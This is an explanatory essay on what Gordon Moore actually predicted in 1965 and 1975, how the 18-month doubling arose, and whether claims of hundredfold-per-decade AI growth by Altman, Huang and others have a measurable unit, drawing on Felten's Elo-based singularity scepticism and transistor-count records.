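# Moore's law and the claim that AI capability could grow a hundredfold each decade

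## What Moore predicted, and how it became a hundredfold per decade

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. It is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and co-founded Intel in 1968. In 1965 Moore wrote that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. An 18-month version has circulated since the 1980s, and many people think it is the original.

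Doubling every 18 months multiplies a quantity by about a hundred every ten years. Some people have applied that figure to artificial intelligence (AI), claiming that its capability could also grow about a hundredfold each decade. Much of the claim's plausibility comes from the history of chips, so it matters what Moore predicted, what evidence he had, and where the 18-month figure came from.

### The cheapest number of components

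An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that holds a circuit's components and the wiring between them. The best-known component is the transistor, an electronic switch. Early chips also held resistors, diodes and capacitors, and Moore counted all these components.

In 1965 chips were expensive and only a few years old. Moore recalled in a September 1997 interview with Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*, that most of them had gone into costly machines such as Minuteman missiles. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) recalls that many customers still wanted to buy single transistors and design their own circuits. *Electronics* magazine asked Moore to forecast the industry's next ten years for its 35th anniversary issue. His article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), argued that chips would become the cheap way to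 make electronics.

The argument starts from the cost of one component. A simple chip costs about the same to make whether it holds five components or ten, since it needs an equivalent piece of silicon and an equivalent package. Doubling the number of components therefore nearly halves the cost of each. But a more complex chip also offers more places where a manufacturing fault can ruin it. The yield, which is the share of finished chips that work, falls as the number of components rises, and the working chips have to pay for the failures. Past a certain number, the falling yield costs more than the sharing saves. In symbols:

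cost per component = C / (n × Y(n))

Here C is the cost of making one chip, n is the number of components on it, and Y(n) is the yield, the fraction of chips that work. Moore's article has no formula for the yield, but an invented example shows why the cost per component has a minimum. In this example, a chip costs $10 to make and the yield falls exponentially, as e^(−n/50). With 10 components on the chip, 82% of the chips work and each component costs $1.22. With 50 components, only 37% work, but each component costs $0.54. With 200 components, fewer than 2% work and each component costs $2.73. The cost per component is lowest at exactly 50 components. If better manufacturing changes the 50 in the exponent to 100, the minimum moves to 100 components and the lowest cost halves.

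Progress in manufacturing thus lowers the minimum cost per component and raises the number of components per circuit at which that minimum occurs. Moore put this number at about ten in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. He expected it to be about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

Some people doubted that yields would allow this. Moore described their reasoning in a public conversation with Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, which was transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005). If only 20% of single transistors work, the sceptics argued, then a circuit of eight transistors works with a probability of 0.2^8, or about one in 390,000. This calculation assumes that transistors fail independently and that their yield stays at 20%. Manufacturers' results already contradicted the calculation. Moore wrote in 1965 that ordinary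 integrated circuits had yields comparable with those of individual transistors. He saw no physical barrier to a yield of 100% and thought that reaching it required only engineering effort.

### A line through a handful of points

The article also contains a second argument. Moore plotted the component counts of existing chips against the year, on a scale where each step up is a doubling, so that steady doubling gives a straight line. His points lay close to a line that rose by one doubling a year, and he extended it to 1975. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history from 2002, that Moore conflated the two arguments.

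The line begins in 1959 with a single transistor, which is 2^0 = 1 component. Six doublings later, in 1965, it reaches 2^6 = 64. Ten more doublings give the forecast for 1975:

64 × 2^10 = 65,536

Moore rounded this to 65,000. Microprocessor Report (2004) objected that 50 components doubled ten times make only 51,200, but Moore started from the 64 components on his line, not the rounded 50 in his text. His figure for 1970 is harder to reconcile with the line, which passes through 2,048 components in that year, about twice the 1,000 he read off his cost curves. A rise from 50 to 1,000 in five years means a doubling about every 14 months, so the cost estimates alone supported somewhat slower growth than the line's yearly doubling.

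Moore had little evidence in either case. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origin of the law, he first drew the line in an internal Fairchild paper, through five points from 1959 to 1964. The first point was a single transistor, not an integrated circuit. For the magazine he had a further point of 50 to 60 components, from a chip still in development. He was therefore extrapolating ten years ahead from about six years of data. In 1997 he said that he had no real sense of how precise the forecast was and that his argument did not need precision.

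He did check that 65,000 components would fit. With the tolerances manufacturers already used, transistors could sit two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 500 to the inch, or 250,000 to the square inch. The circuit would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon discs used then were an inch or more across.

Moore's prediction therefore covered only the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, and only for ten years. He expected the yearly doubling to continue in the short term. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for the rate to change much before 1975. He also foresaw more powerful computers, home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, and he noted that a smaller structure can run faster for the same power per unit of area. But he gave no rate of growth for speed or computing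 power, and he wrote nothing about machine intelligence.

Moore's article does not use the word "law". Mead added it years later, and he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* that he had probably first used the phrase "Moore's law" in a casual chat with a writer.

### The revision of 1975

Ten years on, Moore was at Intel and went back to his forecast. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the complexity of chips had roughly doubled every year since their introduction, and he tried to find out why. Sixteen years of annual doubling, from the single transistor of 1959, should have multiplied the number of components by about 65,000. He split this growth into three factors:

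| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Multiple | Doublings | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 | 42% |

Chips could become larger because manufacturers had reduced the number of defects in a given area of silicon. Finer lines raised the density with the square of the improvement, so that halving the width of lines and gaps makes room for four times as many components. These two factors together explain a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the rest to design, such as better ways to isolate components from each other and layouts that left less silicon unused. (The last two columns follow from his multiples: factors that multiply have to be compared by their doublings.)

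The third factor, cleverness in design, had contributed the most and was nearly exhausted. The densest chip Moore considered was a memory built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), whose active areas lie side by side with almost no wasted space between them. He therefore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Once that was used up, he expected the growth to slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

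His own figures pointed to a slightly faster pace. A 640-fold increase in 16 years is a doubling every 21 months, and in 1995 Moore said he should have drawn that line. He should also have predicted an immediate slowdown. He had placed it five years later because he knew Intel was preparing even larger CCD memories, which never reached the market. Radioactive traces in the packaging material gave off particles that corrupted the stored data, and CCDs were especially sensitive to them. Moore told his audience in 2005 that the doubling time since 1975 had been close to 21 months. Checking whether transistor counts still keep that pace requires later chip records.

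Moore said in 2005 that the industry had managed nine doublings in ten years, where his 1965 forecast had predicted ten. Nine doublings from 64 components give 32,768, which matches the roughly 32,000 components of the CCD memory at the end of his 1975 chart. An error of a factor of two over ten years is small for a guess based on so few data points.

Tuomi is much less impressed. He notes that the 1975 analysis treats the memory chip as having 64,000 components, twice the number on Moore's own chart, which makes the factor of 100 for cleverness too large. Intel sold the chip for only a few months, so it is a doubtful example of the cheapest way to buy components. By comparison, Intel's 8080 processor, from about the same time, had 4,500 transistors.

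Tuomi also noticed a change in what Moore was counting. In 1965 Moore counted the number of components at minimum cost, and in 1975 he counted the largest number on any chip for sale. He defended the change in 1995 by arguing that the two numbers cannot be far apart, because costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum. That is a fair reading of the 1965 curves, but it is harder to reconcile with a chart Moore published in 1979. Tuomi reports that most of the Intel chips on that chart had ten to a thousand times fewer components than the maximum. The two-year doubling therefore describes the most complex chips, and a typical chip could be far simpler.

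### Where the 18 months came from

Dave House, who spent 22 years at Intel and hosted the 2005 conversation, is usually credited with the 18-month version. He told the audience that the doubling of transistors every two years was a nice fact but did little to help sell microprocessors, though it allowed their performance to double about every 18 months. Intel promoted that number, particularly during the "RISC and CISC wars", a commercial contest between two styles of processor design. People then repeated it as though it described the number of transistors. Moore agreed, and said on stage that House deserved the credit for the change.

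Performance could grow faster than the number of transistors because clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, was also rising. Tuomi cites an interview in which Moore explained that a colleague at Intel had combined this rise with the two-year rule. Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year and doubling every 18 months is growth of 59% a year, so a further gain of about 12% a year shortens the doubling time from two years to 18 months.

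A year before House spoke, Microprocessor Report had given a different origin, describing the 18 months as a compromise between Moore's 12 and 24. House's version deserves more weight because he had been at Intel and Moore confirmed it, though both men were speaking from memory. It may still be incomplete, because Tuomi dates the 18-month doubling of transistors to the 1980s and that of microprocessor power to the beginning of the 1990s, the reverse of the order House described.

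Whatever its origin, the 18-month figure came to be attributed to Moore. In April 2002 Intel's website said that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling every 18 months. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's international roadmap, a joint forecast by experts from many companies, used the same definition of Moore's law, although its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed a doubling every three years. *More on Moore's Law*, a letter to *Physics Today* (Brenner, 2001), pointed out that a chart caption in the magazine described a doubling every 18 months, while the curve above it doubled about every 26. Moore had already objected in the 1997 interview, "I never said 18 months". Intel has since corrected the figure, and its *Press Kit* on the law gives a doubling every two years with minimal rise in cost.

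Later versions of Moore's law also changed what it measures, which is a larger change than the number of months. Tuomi lists three versions in which, every 18 months, the processing power of a chip doubles, computing power in general doubles, or the price of computing power halves. Each needs an assumption that Moore's count of components did not. The power of a chip depends on how its designers use the components. The power of a computer also depends on other hardware and on software, and the price of computing power depends on the market. Tuomi grants that any of these statements might be true. But evidence about the number of transistors cannot establish them, so each needs its own measurements.

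### From a doubling time to growth per decade

To compare the versions one needs a single formula. If a quantity doubles at a steady interval, then

growth over T years = 2^(T / doubling time)

with both times in the same unit. Ten years are 120 months, so a doubling time of 18 months gives 120 / 18 = 6.67 doublings, and 2^6.67 is about 102.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings in ten years | Growth in ten years | Origin |
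|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 10 | 1,024 times | Moore, 1965, for components at minimum cost |
| 18 months | 59% | 6.67 | 102 times | Intel's marketing, for processor performance |
| 24 months | 41% | 5 | 32 times | Moore, 1975, for components on the most complex chips |
| 36 months | 26% | 3.33 | 10 times | The 2001 industry roadmap, for near-term microprocessors |

The hundredfold figure therefore comes only from the 18-month version. Growth of exactly a hundredfold in ten years requires a doubling time of 18.06 months, and Moore did not state that rate in 1965 or 1975. A hundredfold increase takes less than seven years at his 1965 rate and more than thirteen at his 1975 rate. The 21-month pace he reported in 2005 gives about 52-fold growth per decade.

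Small differences in the doubling time lead to very large differences in transistor counts over several decades. Microprocessor Report started from 50 transistors in 1965 and calculated how many a chip would have in 2004 under each version. The 12-month version gives 27.4 trillion, the 18-month version 3.3 billion and the 24-month version 37 million. Intel's processors that year had between 125 million and 592 million transistors, well below the 18-month figure but above the 24-month one.

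### An observed regularity that became a target

Moore's law has the form of a scientific law, but it is not as reliable as Newton's law of gravitation, which holds whatever people decide to do. Microprocessor Report compared it to Bode's law, an old rule that each planet lies roughly twice as far from the sun as the one before it. The rule fits our solar system tolerably well, but astronomers do not expect other systems to follow it. Similarly, a line that fits past component counts does not explain them. Judging whether the growth will continue requires examining its causes, and when Moore did this in 1975, he found that the largest of the three causes was running out.

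In 1995 he made a similar check on the industry's finances. A piece of chipmaking equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel was founded, and he expected each next-generation production tool to cost $12 million. The industry's revenue had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986. On the existing trend it would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025, and by the middle of the century chips would make up the entire world economy. Since that is impossible, Moore concluded that the industry's growth had to slow, and that financing would increasingly determine the speed of technical progress.

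The doubling nevertheless continued for decades, partly because companies worked to keep it going. Fortune (2015) reported Moore's view that his prediction was as much an economic observation as a scientific one, and that it took considerable engineering effort by Intel and others to make it come true. Competition gave companies the incentive. Each generation of manufacturing technology made chips cheaper and faster, so a company that fell a generation behind had higher costs and a worse product. Companies that expected their rivals to keep pace had to budget to do the same. In 1997 Moore expected Intel to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, and he estimated the industry's total at $20 billion to $30 billion.

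Companies also used the curve to set their targets, and Moore himself spoke of a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thought Japanese manufacturers had gained the most from having a curve to follow. Once they saw memory chips go from one megabit to four, 16 and 64, they could work out the next step and plan for it. The industry's trade association in the United States later published roadmaps of the materials, tools and line widths needed to stay on the trend.

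Historians disagree about how far he intended this. Moore told the audience in 2005 that he had not meant his 1965 forecast as a challenge. He had wanted to change customers' minds about the cost of chips, and he thought much of the progress would have happened anyway. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, Moore designed it as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep the pace only if other firms developed suitable materials and equipment in time, so he and his closest associates promoted the law across the industry and established the national and international roadmaps. The two accounts conflict less than they seem, since a forecast Moore wrote to persuade customers in 1965 could still become useful for coordinating suppliers once he was running Intel.

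Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. He argues that chips advanced quickly because of unusual economic conditions, in which supply determined development and users' needs played a limited part, and that people later chose whichever version of the law fitted the data. His evidence counts against the strongest form of the idea, that a fixed schedule dictated the pace. He finds that the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade but only about every 54 months in the Pentium families of the 1990s. But a shared target can help suppliers and manufacturers coordinate even when they miss it. How much of the growth came from the target is unknown, because no comparable industry developed chips without one.

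## What a hundredfold growth in machine intelligence would mean

Moore counted components, so other people could check his figures. Machine intelligence has no agreed unit, and people who predict its growth rarely choose one. Their predictions range from a hundredfold to 40-millionfold per decade, partly because they are predicting different quantities.

### Who has said what

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came closest to stating the hundredfold claim. On 26 February 2023 he wrote on social media that a new version of Moore's law could start soon, with the amount of intelligence in the universe doubling every 18 months. That rate comes to about a hundredfold per decade, but Altman did not give a figure for a decade or explain what he meant by intelligence.

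LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* (2023), which draws on reporting by the Chinese outlet The Paper, collected some of the replies. Grady Booch, an American computer scientist, asked what on earth Altman was talking about. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, joked that the amount of hype around AI was doubling every 18 months. A scientist at Meta objected that the statement was too vague because nobody could tell what "intelligence" referred to.

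No one appears to have published a direct claim that AI capability grows a hundredfold per decade and also defined capability. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, often applies the hundredfold figure to Moore's law and says that AI is growing much faster. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT*, he told investors in early 2023 that Moore's law "in its best days" would have delivered a hundredfold gain in a decade. He said that the processing of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, had become a million times faster over the same period, and he hoped for another millionfold gain in the next ten years.

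Huang's figure varies. In a conversation covered in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO*, he put AI's progress at about 100,000-fold per decade and called it "Moore's law squared", although squaring a hundredfold gain gives only 10,000-fold. In London in 2025 he said that AI had advanced a million times in ten years. Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'* noted that he did not say whether he meant hardware or software. In *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) claimed 40 million times more compute in ten years, though the fastest individual machine he described in the same passage is only about 21,000 times faster than the slowest.

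The AI Corner's newsletter article *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years* quotes the CEO as giving a range of 100,000 to 1,000,000 and adding that with numbers so big the difference "really doesn't matter". But the top of that range is ten times the bottom, and a tenfold increase would take five years of doubling every 18 months.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement to a US Senate forum in November 2023, that the "power of models" would increase 1,000 to 10,000 times over the next decade. He gave no unit for this power. *Former Google CEO AI Warning* (Sherrer, 2024) reports a rough calculation he made a year later. He expected two or three new generations of large models in five years, each two to four times as capable as the one before, and spoke of systems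 becoming 50 or 100 times more powerful. His factors give a total increase of between 4 times (two doublings) and 64 times (three quadruplings), so 50 is near the top of the range and 100 is above it.

| Speaker | Growth | What grows | Implied doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Doubling every 18 months | The amount of intelligence in the universe | 18 months | LDCloud |
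| Schmidt, 2023 | 1,000 to 10,000 times in ten years | The power of models | 9 to 12 months | Schmidt |
| Schmidt, 2024 | 50 or 100 times in about five years | The power of AI systems | 9 to 11 months | Sherrer |
| Huang, 2023 | 1 million times in ten years | The speed of processing language models | 6 months | PC Gamer |
| Huang, to Marc Benioff of Salesforce | 100,000 times in ten years | Progress in AI | 7 months | The Decoder |
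| Huang, 2026 | 40 million times in ten years | Compute | Just under 5 months | Huang |

The fourth column is calculated from the second using the formula for steady doubling. The statements are less comparable than this column makes them look, because processing speed could double without intelligence doubling, and vice versa.

### Four things the claim could count

A hundredfold growth in machine intelligence could mean that AI uses a hundred times as much computing, that a given ability costs a hundredth as much, that a single system becomes a hundred times as capable, or that machines do a hundred times as much work in total.

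Computing is the easiest of these to measure. Engineers can count arithmetic operations, so a hundredfold increase has a clear meaning. Most of Huang's figures seem to be of this kind. But computing is an input, and people often treat it as the result. Discover, for example, described research on the computing used to train AI models as research on "AI performance". Other proxies for intelligence give very different growth rates. LDCloud suggests computing power, academic publications, patents and data storage as possible measures of Altman's quantity. The number of AI papers published per year rose from 162,444 in 2010 to 334,497 about a decade later, roughly a doubling rather than a hundredfold increase.

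Cost also has a clear unit. One can track the yearly price of a fixed ability, such as translating a page to a given standard. If the price falls from a dollar to a cent, the same money buys a hundred times as much translation. Altman has moved towards this kind of measure, claiming that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year (quoted in Willison, 2025). However, a system can become a hundred times cheaper without being able to do anything new.

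When most people hear that AI will be a hundred times more intelligent, they probably think of the ability of a single system. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, has made the most literal predictions of this kind. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported his prediction that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human within three decades. By 2024 he was predicting systems 10,000 times smarter than the smartest person (Fortune, 2024). It is unclear what observation would confirm either prediction.

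The total work that machines do depends on three factors:

total machine work = number of systems × speed of each × ability of each

Ten times as many systems, each working ten times as fast, would do a hundred times as much work with no gain in ability. Huang similarly multiplies two increases to argue that demand for computing rose a millionfold in two years. He believes the computing needed for the work rose about 10,000 times and usage perhaps 100 times.

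One way to measure machine intelligence is to count the tasks that machines complete each year to a fixed standard, weighting each task by the hours a skilled person would need for it. This total gives the claim its strongest form, because it has a true zero and could plausibly grow a hundredfold in ten years. It also fits Altman's wording best, since he wrote about an amount of intelligence and not about how intelligent any one machine would be. However, some tasks are beyond any person, so they have no human time to use as a weight. Quantity also cannot always replace quality, because a hundred weak chess players who vote on each move do not necessarily play as well as one strong player.

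Even then, the hundredfold claim is weaker than what Altman literally wrote. Some readers pointed out that he described growth in the universe's intelligence, which includes people as well as machines. Suppose that machines now do 1% of all intellectual work, people do the other 99%, and the human part stays constant. If machine work grows 102-fold in ten years, the total only doubles, from 100 to 201. For the total to double in the first 18 months, as Altman's sentence requires, machine work would have to grow about a hundredfold in that time, from 1 to 101.

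### Which scales allow "a hundred times"

Whether "a hundred times as much" means anything depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where coming second does not mean taking twice as long as the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°, a ratio of 1.36. A ratio scale, such as length, cost or the number of transistors, has a true zero. A chip with 6,400 components has a hundred times as many as a chip with 64, and changing the unit of measurement does not change that ratio.

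The difference is easy to see in symbols. A change of units on a ratio scale multiplies every value by the same number a, which cancels when one value is divided by another:

(a × x₂) / (a × x₁) = x₂ / x₁

An interval scale allows multiplying every value by a positive constant a and then adding a constant b. The ratio of two values then becomes (a × x₂ + b) / (a × x₁ + b), which depends on the choice of b. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order of the values, so even the differences between them lose their meaning.

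IQ is at best an interval scale. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15, so a score describes a person's position among other people. In a normal distribution, only about one person in eight billion would score above 195. Son's computer, at a thousand times the average, would have an IQ of 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above the mean, which no comparison with human test-takers could support.

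Altman's later remarks have the same problem. In 2025, PC Gamer reported his observation that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in resources always adds the same amount to intelligence, but the percentage increase depends on the unit used to measure resources. If a model's resources rise from 10^25 to 10^27 units, the base-10 logarithm rises from 25 to 27, or by 8%. If the unit is a billion times larger, the logarithm rises from 16 to 18, or by 12.5%. The formula therefore puts intelligence on an interval scale, where doubling has no fixed meaning.

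This does not quite contradict what Altman wrote in 2023, because the formula describes one model, and total intelligence can double as the number of models grows. He also argued in 2025, as The Decoder reported, that the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. On that view, it is the value of intelligence that grows rapidly, and that would have to be measured separately.

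### A worked example from chess

Chess has unusually good measurements of ability. Its Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, predict how two players will share the points when they meet. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. The difference between two ratings gives the odds:

odds = 10^(difference / 400)

The odds here are the stronger player's expected points divided by the weaker player's. A lead of 100 rating points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or 64% of the points. A lead of 400 gives 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1, or 99% of the points.

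Suppose a chess program's Elo rating rises from 2000 to 2800. The new version would score a hundred points for every point the old version scored against it, so one could say that the program had become a hundred times better. The new rating is only 1.4 times the old one, but that ratio is meaningless because Elo is an interval scale. Adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same, yet the ratings would become 3000 and 3800, and the ratio would fall to 1.27.

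The hundred has a clearer meaning, since it describes observable results between two versions of a program, but calling the new version a hundred times as able adds an assumption. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed the choice of scale in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He defined a second rating, ExpElo, by raising a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating. ExpElo uses ratios where Elo uses differences, and the two make identical predictions. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year improves in a straight line on one scale and exponentially on the other. Taking the square root of every ExpElo rating would turn the hundredfold improvement into a tenfold one, and the predictions would stay the same if one squared the ratios first.

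Felten thinks Elo is the natural choice because chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI. The U.S. Chess Federation also divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. These choices are weak evidence for his view, since people often use logarithmic scales for convenience. Seismologists, for example, rate earthquakes by magnitude, where one step up means about 32 times as much energy. But an earthquake's energy is a physical quantity independent of the scale, and nobody has found a comparable quantity behind chess skill.

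Chess programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year when Felten wrote. That is 500 points per decade, which makes a program about an 18 to 1 favorite over its predecessor from ten years earlier. Even measured by these odds, which make progress look exponential, chess programs improved more slowly than a hundredfold per decade. Odds of 100 to 1 require a gain of 800 points, which took about 16 years.

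AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* estimates that chess algorithms gain only 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of hardware. A hundredfold increase in hardware is 6.64 doublings, which would add about 200 to 400 points. That gives a program odds of between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1 against the same program on the original hardware. Other kinds of thinking may benefit more from extra computing. The same article makes a very rough estimate that human brains gain about 300 points per doubling in size, based partly on a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. But that correlation comes from people whose brains differ in size by far less than a factor of two, and it does not establish that larger brains cause greater intelligence.

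### Felten's argument about growth rates

Felten used chess as part of a wider argument against the singularity, a hypothetical time when machine intelligence grows so explosively that it changes human life forever. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he describes the theory as a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence. Exponential growth alone is not enough for an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

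Felten's faster case is Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 months. Over fifty years, that makes 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. Felten grants that this was a big deal, but Princeton CITP argues in the second post of the series that it did not fundamentally change human existence. People value computing for what they can do with it, such as finding new drugs, and each further doubling seems to help less. Chess shows the same pattern, with Elo ratings rising in a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

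He then applies this to the mathematician I. J. Good's argument of 1965. Good reasoned that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Whether it does depends on how much a more intelligent designer speeds up progress. If progress per year is proportional to intelligence, then intelligence grows exponentially, as the hundredfold claim requires. Felten supposes instead that designing machines is like playing chess, so that progress per year is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence:

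dI/dT = log I

Here I is intelligence and T is time. The solution grows roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 10 and T = 20, T log T grows about 2.6 times. Felten admits nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but he finds the comparison very plausible and thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof.

The difficulty is that his conclusion depends on the scale, as he partly concedes in the next post. Any measure that grows in a straight line becomes exponential if one exponentiates it, and taking logarithms does the reverse. The same trick works on his equation. If J = e^I, then

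dJ/dT = J × log(log J)

so J grows slightly faster than exponentially. I and J rank all machines in the same order and describe the same history, yet one barely outpaces a straight line and the other explodes. Felten's argument works only if there is a reason to prefer I.

Sami Liedes, a commenter on the third post, argued that one can only rank intelligences, so any number assigned to them is arbitrary and its growth rate is no evidence of a general trend. Felten replied that this might be true of chess but that many tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program mislabels.

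An error rate does have a true zero, but one still has to choose between counting mistakes and counting successes. If errors fall from 10% to 0.1%, the program makes a hundredth as many mistakes, while its share of correct answers rises from 90% to 99.9%, or 1.11 times. Felten takes up the practical value of such gains in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. In his model a right answer is worth R, a wrong answer is worth W, and the average value of a decision is

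value = R − error rate × (R − W)

People use the machine once it makes fewer errors than they do. Its value then rises quickly but soon levels off, because it can never exceed R. Errors can keep halving for years with almost no further benefit, so the value for each task over time looks like a single step. Felten accepts that the model is too simple, since doing one task better may make other tasks possible. One commenter objected that a similar step across nearly all human tasks would change society completely, even if the value of each task were limited.

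Chess also has a limit, because no player can do better than making the best available move in every position. Felten cites research that puts the rating of perfect play at around 3600. In 2018 he put the best programs at about 3400 to 3500, so he expected growth to stop within a few years on either scale. Another commenter replied that machines could then start "growing out" instead of up, since people can make unlimited copies of a program that plays almost perfectly. Felten agreed that this was possible but saw little reason to want the copies. Any count of total machine work would therefore be easy to inflate with work that nobody needs.

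Paul Christiano, another commenter, thought Felten was too quick to treat exponential growth as the natural upper limit. Over long periods, he wrote, almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially, and annual population growth rose from about 0.001% to 1%. He expected limits to slow growth eventually, but did not think anyone had shown that those limits were near. AI's growth rate could therefore rise or fall instead of staying at a hundredfold per decade.

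### Unit, mechanism and test

Moore counted the components on a chip, and two people who counted the same chip would get the same number. The hundredfold claim has a comparable unit only if it refers to computing, cost or a defined amount of work, and it has no unit if it refers to the intelligence of a single system.

Moore also gave a mechanism, which was that better manufacturing lowered the cost of a component. Altman named no cause in his statement. Schmidt mentions more investment, more powerful hardware and better algorithms, and Huang describes a feedback loop in which AI helps engineers build better computers, which allow better AI. These are reasons to expect progress, but none implies a doubling every 18 months.

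Moore's law alone does not explain how machine intelligence would grow a hundredfold. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in January 2016 that it was wrong to expect cheaper computing alone to produce AI that surpasses human intelligence, because nobody understood how general learning works. Hertling (2016), who quotes the passage, thought it misrepresented the importance of Moore's law to AI. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford student project, cites a 2008 article in which Moore himself called a technological singularity unlikely ever to occur.

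Moore's forecast could be proved wrong because it gave a number of components and a year. Altman wrote only that his law could start soon, without giving a starting date or a starting value, so no result could disprove it. A testable version would need both. If machines completed a million hours' worth of skilled work in 2026, for example, a doubling every 18 months would mean about 10 million hours in 2031 and 100 million in 2036. A count of 3 million in 2031 would show that growth had fallen well behind.

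## Chip records: transistor counts and processor performance

Computer chip records are the longest of any used to predict the growth of AI. They cover both the number of transistors on a chip and how much computing it can do. The two rose together until the mid-2000s, which made it easy to treat them as one law. Since then they have grown at different rates and for different reasons.

### Transistor counts since 1971

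Intel released its first microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971. A microprocessor is a chip that holds a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the part that carries out a program's instructions. The 4004 had about 2,300 transistors. By the turn of the millennium a top Pentium 4 had 42 million, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law*. In 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell, a chip for AI, reached about 208 billion. The first and last of these figures are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time:

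208 billion / 2,300 ≈ 90 million ≈ 2^26.4

53 years / 26.4 doublings ≈ 2.0 years per doubling

In *Moore's law* (2023), Our World in Data tracks the highest transistor count of each year from 1971 to 2021 and concludes that the number has doubled about every two years for more than 50 years. Moore predicted this rate in 1975.

The estimate depends on what counts as one chip. Manufacturers print many circuits on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into pieces called dies. The printing equipment can expose only a limited area at a time, which limits the size of a die. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's largest dies were often close to this limit. For Blackwell, Nvidia therefore took two dies, each with about 104 billion transistors, and joined them with a fast connection so that they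 work as a single processor. The chip maker Cerebras went much further in 2020 and kept 84 exposed areas of a wafer together as one chip. Its Wafer Scale Engine 2 has 2.6 trillion transistors.

| What counts as the chip | Transistors | Doublings since 1971 | Average doubling time | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Blackwell die, 2024 | 104 billion | 25.4 | 25.0 months | 28 times |
| Both Blackwell dies, 2024 | 208 billion | 26.4 | 24.1 months | 32 times |
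| Wafer Scale Engine 2, 2020 | 2.6 trillion | 30.1 | 19.6 months | 70 times |

Even the whole wafer falls short of a hundredfold per decade. Over 53 years, counting two dies instead of one changes the average doubling time by only a month. Over two years it makes a large difference, because the second die alone provides the full doubling that Moore's law predicts. A fairer comparison over a short period is between Blackwell and Nvidia's 2026 Rubin, since both join two dies of the maximum size. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell had two years earlier. At that pace a doubling takes 2.9 years, though two products are too few to establish a trend.

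Whether to count two linked dies as one chip is partly a convention. Nvidia had already put two dies on one board in the 2010s, in products such as the K80, but the link between them was relatively slow. Nobody has set how fast the link must be for two dies to count as one chip.

Transistor counts also include parts that the buyer cannot use. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's GH100 die, which has 18,432 small processing cores of one type. Nvidia's products with this die have either 16,896 or 14,592 of them enabled. The rest are largely spares, which let Nvidia switch off faulty cores and still sell the chip. Spares help with the yield problem that Moore described in 1965, as do smaller dies.

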